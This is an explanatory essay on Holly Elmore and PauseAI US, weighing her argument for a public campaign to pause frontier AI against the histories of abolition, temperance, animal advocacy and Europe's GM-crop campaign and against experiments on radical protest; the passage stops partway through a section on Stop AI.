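# Holly Elmore's case for PauseAI from animal advocacy and the history of social movements

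## Who is Holly Elmore, and what is the argument?

Holly Elmore is an American evolutionary biologist turned campaigner. She founded and runs PauseAI US, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models. She works in AI safety, a field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Most people in the field are researchers or policy specialists, but Elmore thinks it also needs a protest movement. Since 2023 she has argued for one by comparing it to the campaigns against slavery and alcohol, the campaign for women's right to vote, and the animal movement, where she used to work.

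### From animal welfare to AI protests

Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she also organised for effective altruism (EA) between 2014 and 2020. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. She then researched wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studying how animals fare in nature and whether people can improve their lives. She has remained concerned about animals, writing in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore* that "Existential safety is every person and every animal's safety."

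That institute, a non-profit, also prompted her change of career. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. YouGov then polled American adults and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour of a pause, depending on the wording; Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 per cent. In an early 2024 interview for The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore said people in AI safety had always told each other that the issue didn't register with the public, and that a politician who heard about it would think them crazy. To her, the polls seemed to show that this was wrong. She expected colleagues to start campaigning, and when few did, she quit her job and began on her own.

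At her first protest, 25 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to download. Her next, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven protests around the world ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It got less press than she had hoped. Elmore guessed that journalists could follow a quarrel with a named company more easily than a plea to governments, which was partly why she picked OpenAI as her next target.

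By then she was incorporating PauseAI US, which is easily confused with two other groups. PauseAI is a global network that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI lists the American group among its national organisations, each with its own campaigns, but da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call it a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. Two former PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out because they wanted illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI US rules out both law-breaking and violence. Reporters pressed her on the rule against violence in April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect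 had posted on the global network's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

### What PauseAI US asks for and does

The organisation wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI. A plainer version on its website, quoted in *What's your p(Pause)?*, a London Futurists podcast episode with Elmore, is "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." The staff also see other ways to succeed. On its donation page, PauseAI US predicts that "most of our positive impact will likely come from moving the Overton window", the range of positions that the public or a community treats as acceptable to discuss. The idea is that once people can talk about stopping AI altogether, a politician who proposes only to regulate it looks moderate.

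PauseAI US works through media (including protests), volunteer groups and lobbying by constituents. It says it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. These figures measure effort and don't show how many lawmakers changed their minds.

In April 2026, volunteers went to Washington for a conference on grassroots lobbying, the group's first nationwide one according to its announcement, *PauseCon US*. An attendee from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, described it in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The organisers had arranged congressional meetings for at least sixty people. Volunteers asked each office to back a treaty between the United States and China and to speak publicly about extinction risk. As a compromise, they proposed the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill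 from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The attendee arrived wary because of arguments online and left more sympathetic, but found the meetings hard to judge because a staffer's job is to make people feel heard. The protest at the Capitol drew little outside attention. The attendee also reported that there were about 30 local groups that spring, with a target of 75 for the year.

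Elmore does all this with little money. Going into 2026, she had a staff of three and a projected budget of about $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000.

### The 2023 essay

Elmore argued for all this in "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public", which she posted in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Effective altruists were the natural people to persuade because they supplied much of the money and many of the staff for AI safety, nearly all of which went to technical research or to quiet influence through jobs in AI companies and government.

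Elmore did not think this strategy had been foolish. She told The Inside View that for at least ten years nobody could raise the subject with a congressman without sounding mad, so the remaining options were to solve the problem technically and to influence the people building the AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI risk into the Overton window, but the strategy had not changed.

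Much of the essay relies on two terms from activism. **Inside game** means trying to change an institution from within, for example as its employee or adviser. **Outside game** means pressuring it from outside, for example through protest or public campaigning.

Elmore argues that advocacy has changed societies before, citing abolition, women's suffrage and temperance. She concedes that causes are hard to prove in such cases and that larger forces were at work. But she thinks public pressure is worth trying even if it makes the difference only occasionally, because the stakes are high and few people are trying it. In her view, pressure would give politicians cover against industry lobbyists. It would also help outside evaluators, who depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. They would have more bargaining power if the companies needed a good evaluation to reassure voters.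 She thinks even bureaucracy would help, because it is slow. Federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental impact assessment. Builders complain about that delay, but Elmore would welcome it for AI because some experts expected catastrophe within five years.

Elmore also argues that movements do best with people both inside and outside the institutions they want to change. Her model is animal advocacy, where the Humane League, which both negotiates with food companies and protests against them, falls somewhere in the middle of the range. A company has more reason to deal with moderates when the alternative is facing radicals, and a radical demand makes a moderate one look modest by comparison.

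AI safety, by contrast, had almost no outside game in 2023. Elmore thought this caused two problems besides the missed opportunity. First, ordinary people are baffled when someone helps build a technology in order to protect them from it, and may conclude that the danger isn't serious or that the person isn't sincere. Second, people who draw a salary from a company, or hope to, come to share its views. On The Inside View, she asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties.

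This part of the essay has aged most. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes an October 2026 rally held during a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, but not PauseAI US. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still thinks grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group and so has a stake in the answer, but the outside game now exists and the complaint is about its funding.

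The last step in the argument is the choice of message. Elmore uses "pause" to mean a global, indefinite moratorium on developing frontier AI models until it is safe to proceed. The open letter had asked for a six-month pause. Others in that year's EA debate preferred to wait and stop when it would be most useful, just before the systems became dangerous. Elmore dismisses this idea. She told The Inside View that nobody knows where that point is, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem.

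"Pause AI" is also hard to misunderstand. "Align AI", meaning make it do what people intend, takes too long to explain, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A call to pause also shifts the burden of proof to the companies, which would have to show that their product is safe. At present, their critics have to show that it is not. Elmore thought a pause was feasible because few companies could afford to train frontier models and nearly all of them bought their chips from Nvidia.

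She acknowledges two dangers. One is that if a divisive politician adopted the slogan, half the country might quickly turn against it. The other is that researchers could keep improving their training methods while a pause limits computing power. The first large training run after the pause would then combine better methods with much more computing power, and could produce a sudden, unpredicted jump in ability. A limit that rises on a schedule would reduce this risk, and on balance she still expects a pause to buy time.

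At most, the comparisons to abolition and cage-free eggs support public campaigning in general, and they would support a campaign to license AI companies equally well. The case for a pause in particular depends on claims about how dangerous AI is and whether anyone could enforce a halt.

### The charge against people who work with AI companies

In 2023 Elmore still presented outside pressure as a complement to the inside game, whose existing strategies she called strong. By early 2024 she had told The Inside View that people who care about AI safety should not work for AI companies at all. In 2025 she published the post *Selling out to AI companies is bad*. That November Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large EA-aligned funder, announced that he was moving to the AI company Anthropic, in a post that put a significant probability on such companies' technology destroying humanity's future.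 Elmore publicly replied "Sellout". In December she compared people in Carlsmith's position unfavourably with abolitionists, and in 2026 she wrote a series on "callouts", her word for criticising individuals in public.

Elmore now argues that working with AI companies should carry moral stigma, meaning social disapproval of both the activity and the people who take part in it. In a post quoted by a commenter under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, she wrote, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." Her criticism applies most strongly to people who share her fears. A commenter in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* understood her targets to be people who think the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of killing everyone but still take a salary from the companies, or stay friends with those who do.

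This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 essay. If insiders and outsiders need each other, a campaign to shame insiders out of their jobs weakens one side of the partnership. Elmore could answer that an insider whom the company has captured was never a partner. But then her case depends on how often AI companies capture insiders, which the history of other movements cannot settle.

It has also lost her allies. In September 2026 the global PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, saying that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought this was a poor reason, regardless of their views on Elmore, because judging character is an ordinary part of holding people to account.

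### Three uses of a comparison

Elmore's comparisons do different jobs at different times, and her critics do not always attack the same one.

Sometimes a comparison is used as evidence that a tactic works. Campaigners agitated against slavery and for women's votes, and the law changed, so agitation might change the law on AI too. Because this is a causal claim, a critic can ask whether the law would have changed anyway, what became of movements that tried the same tactics and failed, and whether a method that took decades can work when AI may leave only a few years to act.

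At other times she uses a comparison as a model of how to organise. Here she wants to copy an approach from animal advocacy, in which radicals and moderates pressure the same company in different ways. Even if this works for hens, it may not work for AI. AI companies may not fear for their public image the way companies that buy eggs do. AI safety is also a small field, where the protester and the insider may have been friends for ten years, so a company may not distinguish between them.

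The comparison with slavery is a moral judgement about what people at AI companies are doing and how much they are to blame for it. Evidence about the success of protests could not confirm or refute it. The usual replies are about what those people know, what they intend, and how likely the harm is.

Callouts belong under two of these headings because Elmore thinks both that the people she names deserve them and that they work. According to a commenter's summary of her case under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, an angry confrontation may be the first step to changing someone's mind, and callouts bring in donors and recruits. The same commenter doubted that harsh moral condemnation had done much for animals.

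## Do past movements show that public pressure could slow AI?

Elmore's 2023 essay offers four American campaigns as evidence that advocacy works. Harriet Beecher Stowe opposed slavery by writing *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Frederick Douglass by lecturing and John Brown by leading armed uprisings. Elmore thinks their efforts strengthened the public's will to abolish slavery, and eventually the government's. The National Woman's Party lobbied, staged publicity stunts and practised civil disobedience until President Woodrow Wilson and enough legislators backed the 19th Amendment, which guaranteed women the vote. The temperance movement won a national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Mothers Against Drunk Driving made drunk driving shameful and helped raise the legal drinking age to 21.

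These campaigns applied different kinds of pressure. Stowe and Douglass appealed to the consciences of readers and audiences, whereas the National Woman's Party targeted particular politicians. Temperance campaigners applied pressure in private life, with the slogan "the lips that touch liquor shall never touch mine". Together, the campaigns used most of the methods Elmore wants to use on AI, including stigma.

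Prohibition is the closest of the four to an AI pause, because it outlawed a large and profitable industry across a whole country. But Americans repealed it after 13 years. This doesn't contradict Elmore, who claims only that advocates got the change they wanted, "whether that change ended up being desirable or not". Still, an AI pause would have to last until somebody worked out how to make the technology safe, so a movement that could win a ban but not keep it would be of limited help.

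She argues only that humanitarian concern must have had something to do with the Civil War. This causal claim is also modest, because a campaign can contribute to a change that would have happened anyway.

Elmore's fallback argument, that even an occasional success would justify the effort, works only if pressure is more likely to help than to hurt. One commenter under the essay worried that pressure would hurt, and asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed a 2023 open letter on AI risk if the protests had begun six months earlier. Elmore thinks AI will become a partisan issue whether or not safety advocates get involved, and that if they keep quiet, the public will hear only from the industry and politicians.

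### How likely was abolition?

All four campaigns are famous victories, and people forget the movements that failed, so these examples can't show how often public pressure works.

Many efforts against slavery failed. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, described some of them in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. He won limits on how the colonists could coerce them, but not abolition. Before the eighteenth century, Brown said, people challenged particular practices in particular places, but nobody organised a movement against slavery itself.

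Even widespread disapproval of slavery was not enough to end it. Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that in the 1770s Britons and Americans each blamed the other side for slavery, and very little changed. He thinks the American Revolution made a movement possible. Until then, Britain's political elite had kept quiet about a system that benefited everyone except the enslaved. Once the elite split over America, it became useful to accuse opponents of complicity in slavery. Brown thinks slavery could otherwise have lasted well into the twentieth century, and he told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely".

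Brown's account gives Elmore's argument mixed support. He rejects the view that economic progress would have ended slavery without the abolitionists. The British movement arose when the slave trade was at its height, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. This suggests that campaigners can defeat a thriving industry, as Elmore's argument requires. But if the abolitionists also needed a well-timed revolution, the same tactics might usually fail. Brown adds that ideals alone could not have succeeded, because abolition also had to seem useful to powerful people, and it is not obvious which powerful people would gain from an AI pause.

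Another difficulty is that movements can take decades to change the law, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within five years. In Transformer's late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from how quickly the British abolitionists changed the public's mind. Changing the law took longer. Campaigners founded their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three more decades. Ending slavery in the United States took a war.

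On the other hand, abolition is a model for how one country's decision can spread, as a pause would have to. Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the strongest state and used diplomatic and military pressure to make others give up the slave trade. Brown thinks the United States has comparable influence now. That gives Elmore a reason to focus on American voters, although they would have to want their government to press other countries as hard as Britain did.

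### Europe's refusal of genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is a closer match for AI than any of Elmore's four examples. Activists there stopped a lucrative new technology even though they had no disaster to point to.

Campaigners had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, when most people knew little about the technology. Public opposition then rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed people around that time, although neither was related to GM food, and newspaper coverage turned hostile. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Under pressure from campaigners, the major supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products. In June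 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, and approvals stopped until 2002. The effect has lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, while American farmers grew them on more than 70 million.

The protests were small, and none in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others demonstrated naked at the World Food Summit.

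So public pressure can stop a technology, at least in one region. But the European activists had advantages that Elmore lacks. Green parties sat in several national governments, and each government could act without waiting for a treaty. Many politicians now see AI as an arms race, but they did not see GM crops that way. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. By comparison, a single network of pro-AI campaign groups, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer.

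GM food also offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss, whereas many people use AI every day. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a pause on training new models would leave people with the AI they already have. YouGov also found that people who use AI tools more often are more worried about AI.

Scientists have studied GM food for decades and broadly agree that it is safe. The campaign against GM food therefore supports Elmore's claim that protest can stop a technology, but it also suggests that protest can stop one that isn't dangerous.

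### Who has to prove what?

Elmore wants AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before they build them. A commenter under her essay objected that societies have rarely required this of inventors. They let people develop and sell a technology, then restrict it once the damage is clear, as they did with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even for medicines, American regulators have required proof of safety only since 1938. The commenter didn't trust public opinion to do better, and cited a survey in which 70 per cent of Russians and 62 per cent of Italians called GM food unsafe.

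Other commenters disagreed. One pointed out that for the past half-century Western governments have made manufacturers and builders ensure that toys, houses and bridges are safe. The objector answered that those rules came after decades of experience with the products, often after people had been harmed. The reply was that engineers now try to identify risks before they build anything, and that courts can hold a company liable for ignoring a danger it knew about.

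Another commenter proposed splitting the burden of proof. Critics of AI should have to show that it could be dangerous in principle, which the commenter thought they had already done, and each developer should then have to show that its own system is safe. The commenter drew an analogy to nuclear weapons, where nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking the makers to show that the risk of an accident was low.

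The objector thought this made sense, but said it supported creating an agency to approve individual models, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, rather than a general pause. The reply was that Elmore's pause lasts only "until it is safe to proceed", so a developer with good enough evidence could go ahead under either arrangement. If so, much of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence would have to be and whether anyone could supply it soon.

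The objector's history is broadly right, and it suggests that governments will wait for something to go wrong before they restrict AI, which is bad news for Elmore. It is less persuasive as a reason to wait. Governments could restrict asbestos after it had killed people because the harm, though terrible, left them able to act. Waiting would be a reasonable policy for AI if small disasters came before large ones, but Elmore's case assumes that people can't count on that.

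### What the polls measure

GM campaigners succeeded once the public had turned against the crops, and Elmore thinks most Americans already want to slow AI down. Besides the polls on a six-month pause, she cites one from August 2023 in which 76 per cent of American adults worried about extinction from AI and 82 per cent wanted developers to go slowly. That support has not faded, since just under two-thirds of American adults in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) backed an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe.

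A commenter replied that almost half of American adults also say they "support a ban on factory farming". Agreeing with a pollster doesn't commit anyone to act, and the commenter thought campaigners should look instead at salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote.

In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank, found that 49 per cent of Americans with an opinion supported a ban on factory farming and 47 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet 97 per cent of respondents in the same survey agreed that eating meat is a personal choice. Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer, suspected that people were not thinking through what a ban would mean, so it asked again about slaughterhouses, this time giving an argument on each side and telling people to explain their answers. Of 2,698 adults, about 16 per cent supported a ban and 68 per cent opposed it. The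 question was part of a larger project on rodent poisons that Elmore had worked on.

One of the survey researchers defended the AI polls in the comments under Elmore's essay. The researcher argued that most people eat meat, so they would lose something under a ban on factory farming, and they may also feel that they ought to disapprove of factory farms. Neither consideration seemed to apply to an AI pause. The researcher concluded that some questions produce misleadingly high support, but that this doesn't make every high figure meaningless.

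The poll results favour the researcher's view. When Rethink Priorities repeated the pause poll with more neutral wording, support dropped by at most ten points and was still about twice the opposition, whereas support for banning slaughterhouses had fallen by well over half. But the pause poll's respondents had not yet been exposed to an industry campaign against a pause.

Another commenter thought a pause should be much easier to sell than animal welfare because AI threatens the life of everyone campaigners talk to, so they can appeal to self-interest rather than altruism. Elmore agreed and couldn't believe she had left this out of the essay. Brown's work suggests why this matters, since he thinks people seldom act on their moral views. His best analogy for past attitudes to slavery is how people now regard eating meat, which they know is cruel but do anyway.

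But fear for one's own life only moves people who believe in the danger. A volunteer who hands out flyers for the global PauseAI estimated that between a quarter and half of passers-by were open to the idea that AI could cause extinction. Most of the others didn't argue, but they paid more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses.

Salience is harder to measure than support. In one early survey, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, but Medicare and Social Security did no better. In 2026, contributors to The Argument, an online magazine, discussed what might push AI up the list, and one feared it would take a crisis. Another compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

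Voters have not divided neatly by party either, though Elmore's great worry about going public was that they would. Public Citizen (2026) collected several polls, including one on whether federal law should override states' AI rules. Trump voters opposed this by 43 per cent to 25, as did 70 per cent of Harris voters.

### Small protests and the 2026 elections

Few people turn up to protests for a pause, which is odd if so many people want one. Elmore said that her San Francisco protests had stayed at between 25 and 40 people, though her group had added other cities. In 2024 she attributed the low turnout to temperament, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Newer organisers have also drawn small crowds in San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people in September 2026,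 and KQED counted about two dozen at OpenAI's office in October, although activists rallied in 50 cities and campuses that day.

Protests in Britain have drawn larger crowds. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds of people marched through London on 5 December in a protest that Extinction Rebellion helped to organise. Mills also reports that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November.

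Elmore has argued online that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. A critic who had joined large protests against an American internet bill and a German railway station didn't remember smaller ones leading up to them, and thought that a movement that hasn't grown for many months is unlikely to start. Elmore replied that one-off marches draw on older organising, and that the Women's March, which looked sudden, grew out of a long history of small demonstrations.

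Another participant took a position between them, arguing that small protests may not grow by themselves but leave an organisation in place that can respond to a major event. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany had mass protests because it already had a strong environmental movement, while countries without one barely reacted. The GM campaign also fits this account, since activists had been working for about a decade before people began to listen to them after mad cow disease. On this view, a protest by two dozen people outside OpenAI is worthwhile, but its success depends on an event the protesters don't control.

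The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test of how much AI matters to voters than any poll. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

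This is the best evidence so far that public pressure on AI can reach politicians. It is weaker evidence that such pressure could bring about a pause, because the candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Congress could act on all of those while the companies kept training larger models.

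## Does the animal movement's mix of insiders and protesters carry over to AI?

The animal movement often pressures companies directly instead of going through elected politicians. Its corporate campaigns organise public pressure on a company to adopt a specific policy, such as buying only cage-free eggs. In her 2023 essay, Elmore credits these campaigns, along with ballot measures in Massachusetts and California, with a huge share of the good that effective altruists have done. Several people had told her they wanted to create "a Humane League for AI", which would ask AI companies for reforms, and preferred this to the public campaigning she proposed. She pointed out that the Humane League, which asks food companies for welfare pledges, also holds protests.

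### Why a company signs

Direct Action Everywhere is more radical than the Humane League. Elmore writes that its activists might break into a factory farm at night, rescue some animals and film the conditions. A company that turns down the moderates still has to worry about these radicals.

The groups don't have to coordinate, or even take the same view of a company. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up developing "clean meat", which is grown from cells. Meanwhile, the Humane League was targeting Tyson on social media.

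To see how the pressure works, suppose (with invented numbers) that switching to cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain $10 million, while refusing would cost it $2 million in lost goodwill. The chain refuses. A protest campaign raises the cost of refusing to $8 million, which still isn't enough. But if the chain also expects to lose another $5 million because activists will publish footage from its suppliers' barns, the expected cost of refusing rises to $13 million and the chain agrees to switch.

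This only works if signing stops the trouble. If the footage would come out anyway and do the same damage, the chain would lose $15 million by signing and $13 million by refusing, so it would refuse. Moderates can promise to end only their own campaign. Radicals therefore help most when a pledge also gives the company some protection from them, perhaps because footage does less harm to a company that has already promised to change.

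The animal movement's mix of insiders and protesters is hard to carry over to AI. PauseAI US wants frontier development to stop, so it has no obvious reason to leave a company alone for agreeing to some safety tests.

### From eggs to AI models

Elmore conceded in 2023 that AI companies had little reason to make voluntary changes, but she thought they would have more once the public distrusted them, because a pledge would then improve their image. A request for outside testing could succeed this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that letting independent evaluators examine its models costs an AI company $20 million in staff time and delays. A campaign that threatens to cost it $30 million in lost customers and recruits would be enough to make it agree.

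The company would lose its main business if it paused. If that loss came to $20 billion, campaigners would have to do more than 600 times as much damage as in the testing example. Much of the loss would come from customers leaving for rivals that hadn't paused. Unlike a pledge from one company, a law or treaty could prevent this by stopping the rivals too. The animal movement also uses laws, such as California's Proposition 12, to bind companies that never made a pledge.

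Some campaigners have tried to make a pause something a company could agree to. At the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026, where Elmore gave a speech, one demand was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does too, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. This promise is easy to make because the company doesn't have to do anything until its rivals agree. For the same reason, it would achieve little by itself, though it might make it awkward for a company to lobby against a treaty later. Transformer also doubted that such a hedged demand could draw large crowds.

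Even a modest pledge is only useful if someone can check it. An inspector can see whether hens are in cages, but it is harder to tell whether an AI company tested a model thoroughly or picked tests it expected the model to pass. One animal welfare researcher who has also joined AI protests advised campaigners to choose demands that companies can't easily game. The researcher also saw room for shareholder activism, which became more practical when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Another participant in that discussion suggested starting with companies that lag on safety, so that the leaders feel less pressure to cut corners.

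Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, doubts that activists are the main cause of change even in the animal movement. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation hosted by the forum user jacobjacob, he suggested that good substitutes for meat might matter more than all vegan activism, just as reliable birth control may have done more for women than campaigning did. He granted that activists help win funding for research on substitutes. If he is right, the comparison is less favorable to a pause, because Tyson could one day sell meat without slaughtering animals, while an AI company that stopped building more capable models would have only its existing ones to sell.

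### Do radicals embarrass the moderates?

Elmore had often heard the fear that one group's behaviour would reflect on everyone in AI safety and lead AI companies to stop cooperating. She told The Inside View that people from other organisations had raised this fear with her privately. They didn't necessarily disagree with her about a pause, but worried that confronting the companies would hurt another group that needed a good relationship with them.

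Elmore answered in the essay that animal advocates seldom have this fear, although some of them perform radical stunts. In her experience, radical vegans can make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions.

Two commenters had experienced the opposite. One had spent several years campaigning for a ban on fur farming. People often told the campaigner they didn't support the campaign's tactics, meaning throwing paint on fur coats and letting animals out of cages, though the campaigner's organisation had never done either. The people who said this were mostly neutral or sympathetic acquaintances. But the campaigner thought AI protesters were in a better position, because people feel sorry for a farmer or the owner of a ruined coat, while the obvious victims of an AI pause would be a few very rich companies.

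The other commenter had found that people were less willing to listen to arguments about animal welfare after vegans swore at them. The commenter preferred considerate activism, and guessed that Martin Luther King and the animal group Mercy for Animals had done much more good than Malcolm X and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which is known for provocative stunts. The commenter argued that hostility makes people reason worse and can escalate into threats or violence, and that it is easier for a friendly movement to become hostile later than for a hostile one to become friendly.

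Elmore agreed that campaigners should begin with friendly tactics and said she would be relieved if those kept working. But she wouldn't rule out hostility, which she thought sometimes works when nothing else does. "People think they hate PETA while updating in their direction," she wrote, and they then forget that they ever thought differently. In her account, radicals set the direction of change and moderate groups get the credit. She thought advocates should never use violence. She also thought the argument misidentified the aggressor, because the AI companies were the ones being hostile and reckless.

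Elmore's claim about PETA is hard to test by asking people because, if it is right, those who changed their minds won't remember doing so. The critic still guessed that PETA does more harm than good, but was unsure and wanted better evidence. One suggestion was to show people either a confrontational or a considerate AI protest and then measure their attitudes.

King is also a less clear example than the critic thought. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes in an article on protest research that civil rights activists marched on roads and bridges and broke segregation laws until the police arrested them. They were highly disruptive and still won popular support. A movement can speak kindly of its opponents and still be very disruptive to them, so evidence against disruption isn't necessarily evidence against a harsh tone, or the reverse.

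### What the experiments found

Researchers have run experiments like the one the critic wanted, though on other causes. One is a 2018 study, cited by the critic, by the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg. *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (Stanford News, 2018) describes how 800 people each read one of four news stories about white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. In one story nobody was violent, and in the others one side or both were. When only the anti-racists were violent, readers found them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more. Violence by the white nationalists didn't reduce support for them, because readers already thought them extremely unreasonable.

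This supports Elmore's rule against violence, which her critic shared. It doesn't settle their disagreement about hostile but peaceful protest.

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which Americans read about protesters for causes such as animal rights, some of whom blocked highways or vandalised property. People supported a movement less when its protesters did these things, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views. Conservatives, for example, became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic.

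The same researchers surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally believed it would win the public over. This is a reason to be cautious about any campaigner's sense of what persuades people, including Elmore's view of what PETA achieves.

But Elmore could accept all of this, because she claims that unpopular radicals help other groups, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group used peaceful tactics, such as marches. Others read that it used radical ones: its activists blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated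 violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale. Support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, apparently because it seemed less extreme by comparison. In a second experiment, with 1,656 participants, radical climate activists damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees, and support for the moderate group rose from about 69 to 73 out of 100. Neither experiment found that the radicals reduced support for the broader cause.

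These small gains came from radical tactics. Radical aims did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment. One version of the first group wanted to end all human consumption of animals, which helped the moderates about as little as a modest request for better farms. This is a difficulty for Elmore's case, because PauseAI US combines a radical demand with mild tactics. But Simpson and colleagues measured support for groups. They didn't test whether a demand to stop AI makes regulation look moderate to a politician, as PauseAI US hopes.

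Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may also have exaggerated the benefit. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages them to compare. Outside the study, people who hear about a blockade one month and a petition the next might just remember that they dislike activists.

Later studies had different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens reacted to climate protests, from a peaceful march to an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme actions. They did not increase support for a more moderate group.

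On the other hand, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found that radical protests by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads, were linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes an experiment comparing extreme and moderate climate protests. The extreme protests made people like the protesters less, but worry more about climate change and feel more willing to act on it.

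Disruptive activists usually make themselves unpopular, and researchers haven't settled whether this helps or hurts the rest of their movement. The French study is evidence against Elmore's view, and it deserves a lot of weight because its sample was large and representative. None of the studies were about AI.

They also tested only the half of her model that concerns public opinion. A company may give in to activists whom the public dislikes, to end the disruption. Feinberg and colleagues call their finding a dilemma because earlier research suggests that extreme protest can pressure institutions effectively.

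### The radicals PauseAI turned away

Elmore expelled the founders of Stop AI for wanting to break the law, which seems odd if radicals can be so useful. The global PauseAI is strict too, counting property damage as violence and forbidding its volunteers even to chain themselves to doors.

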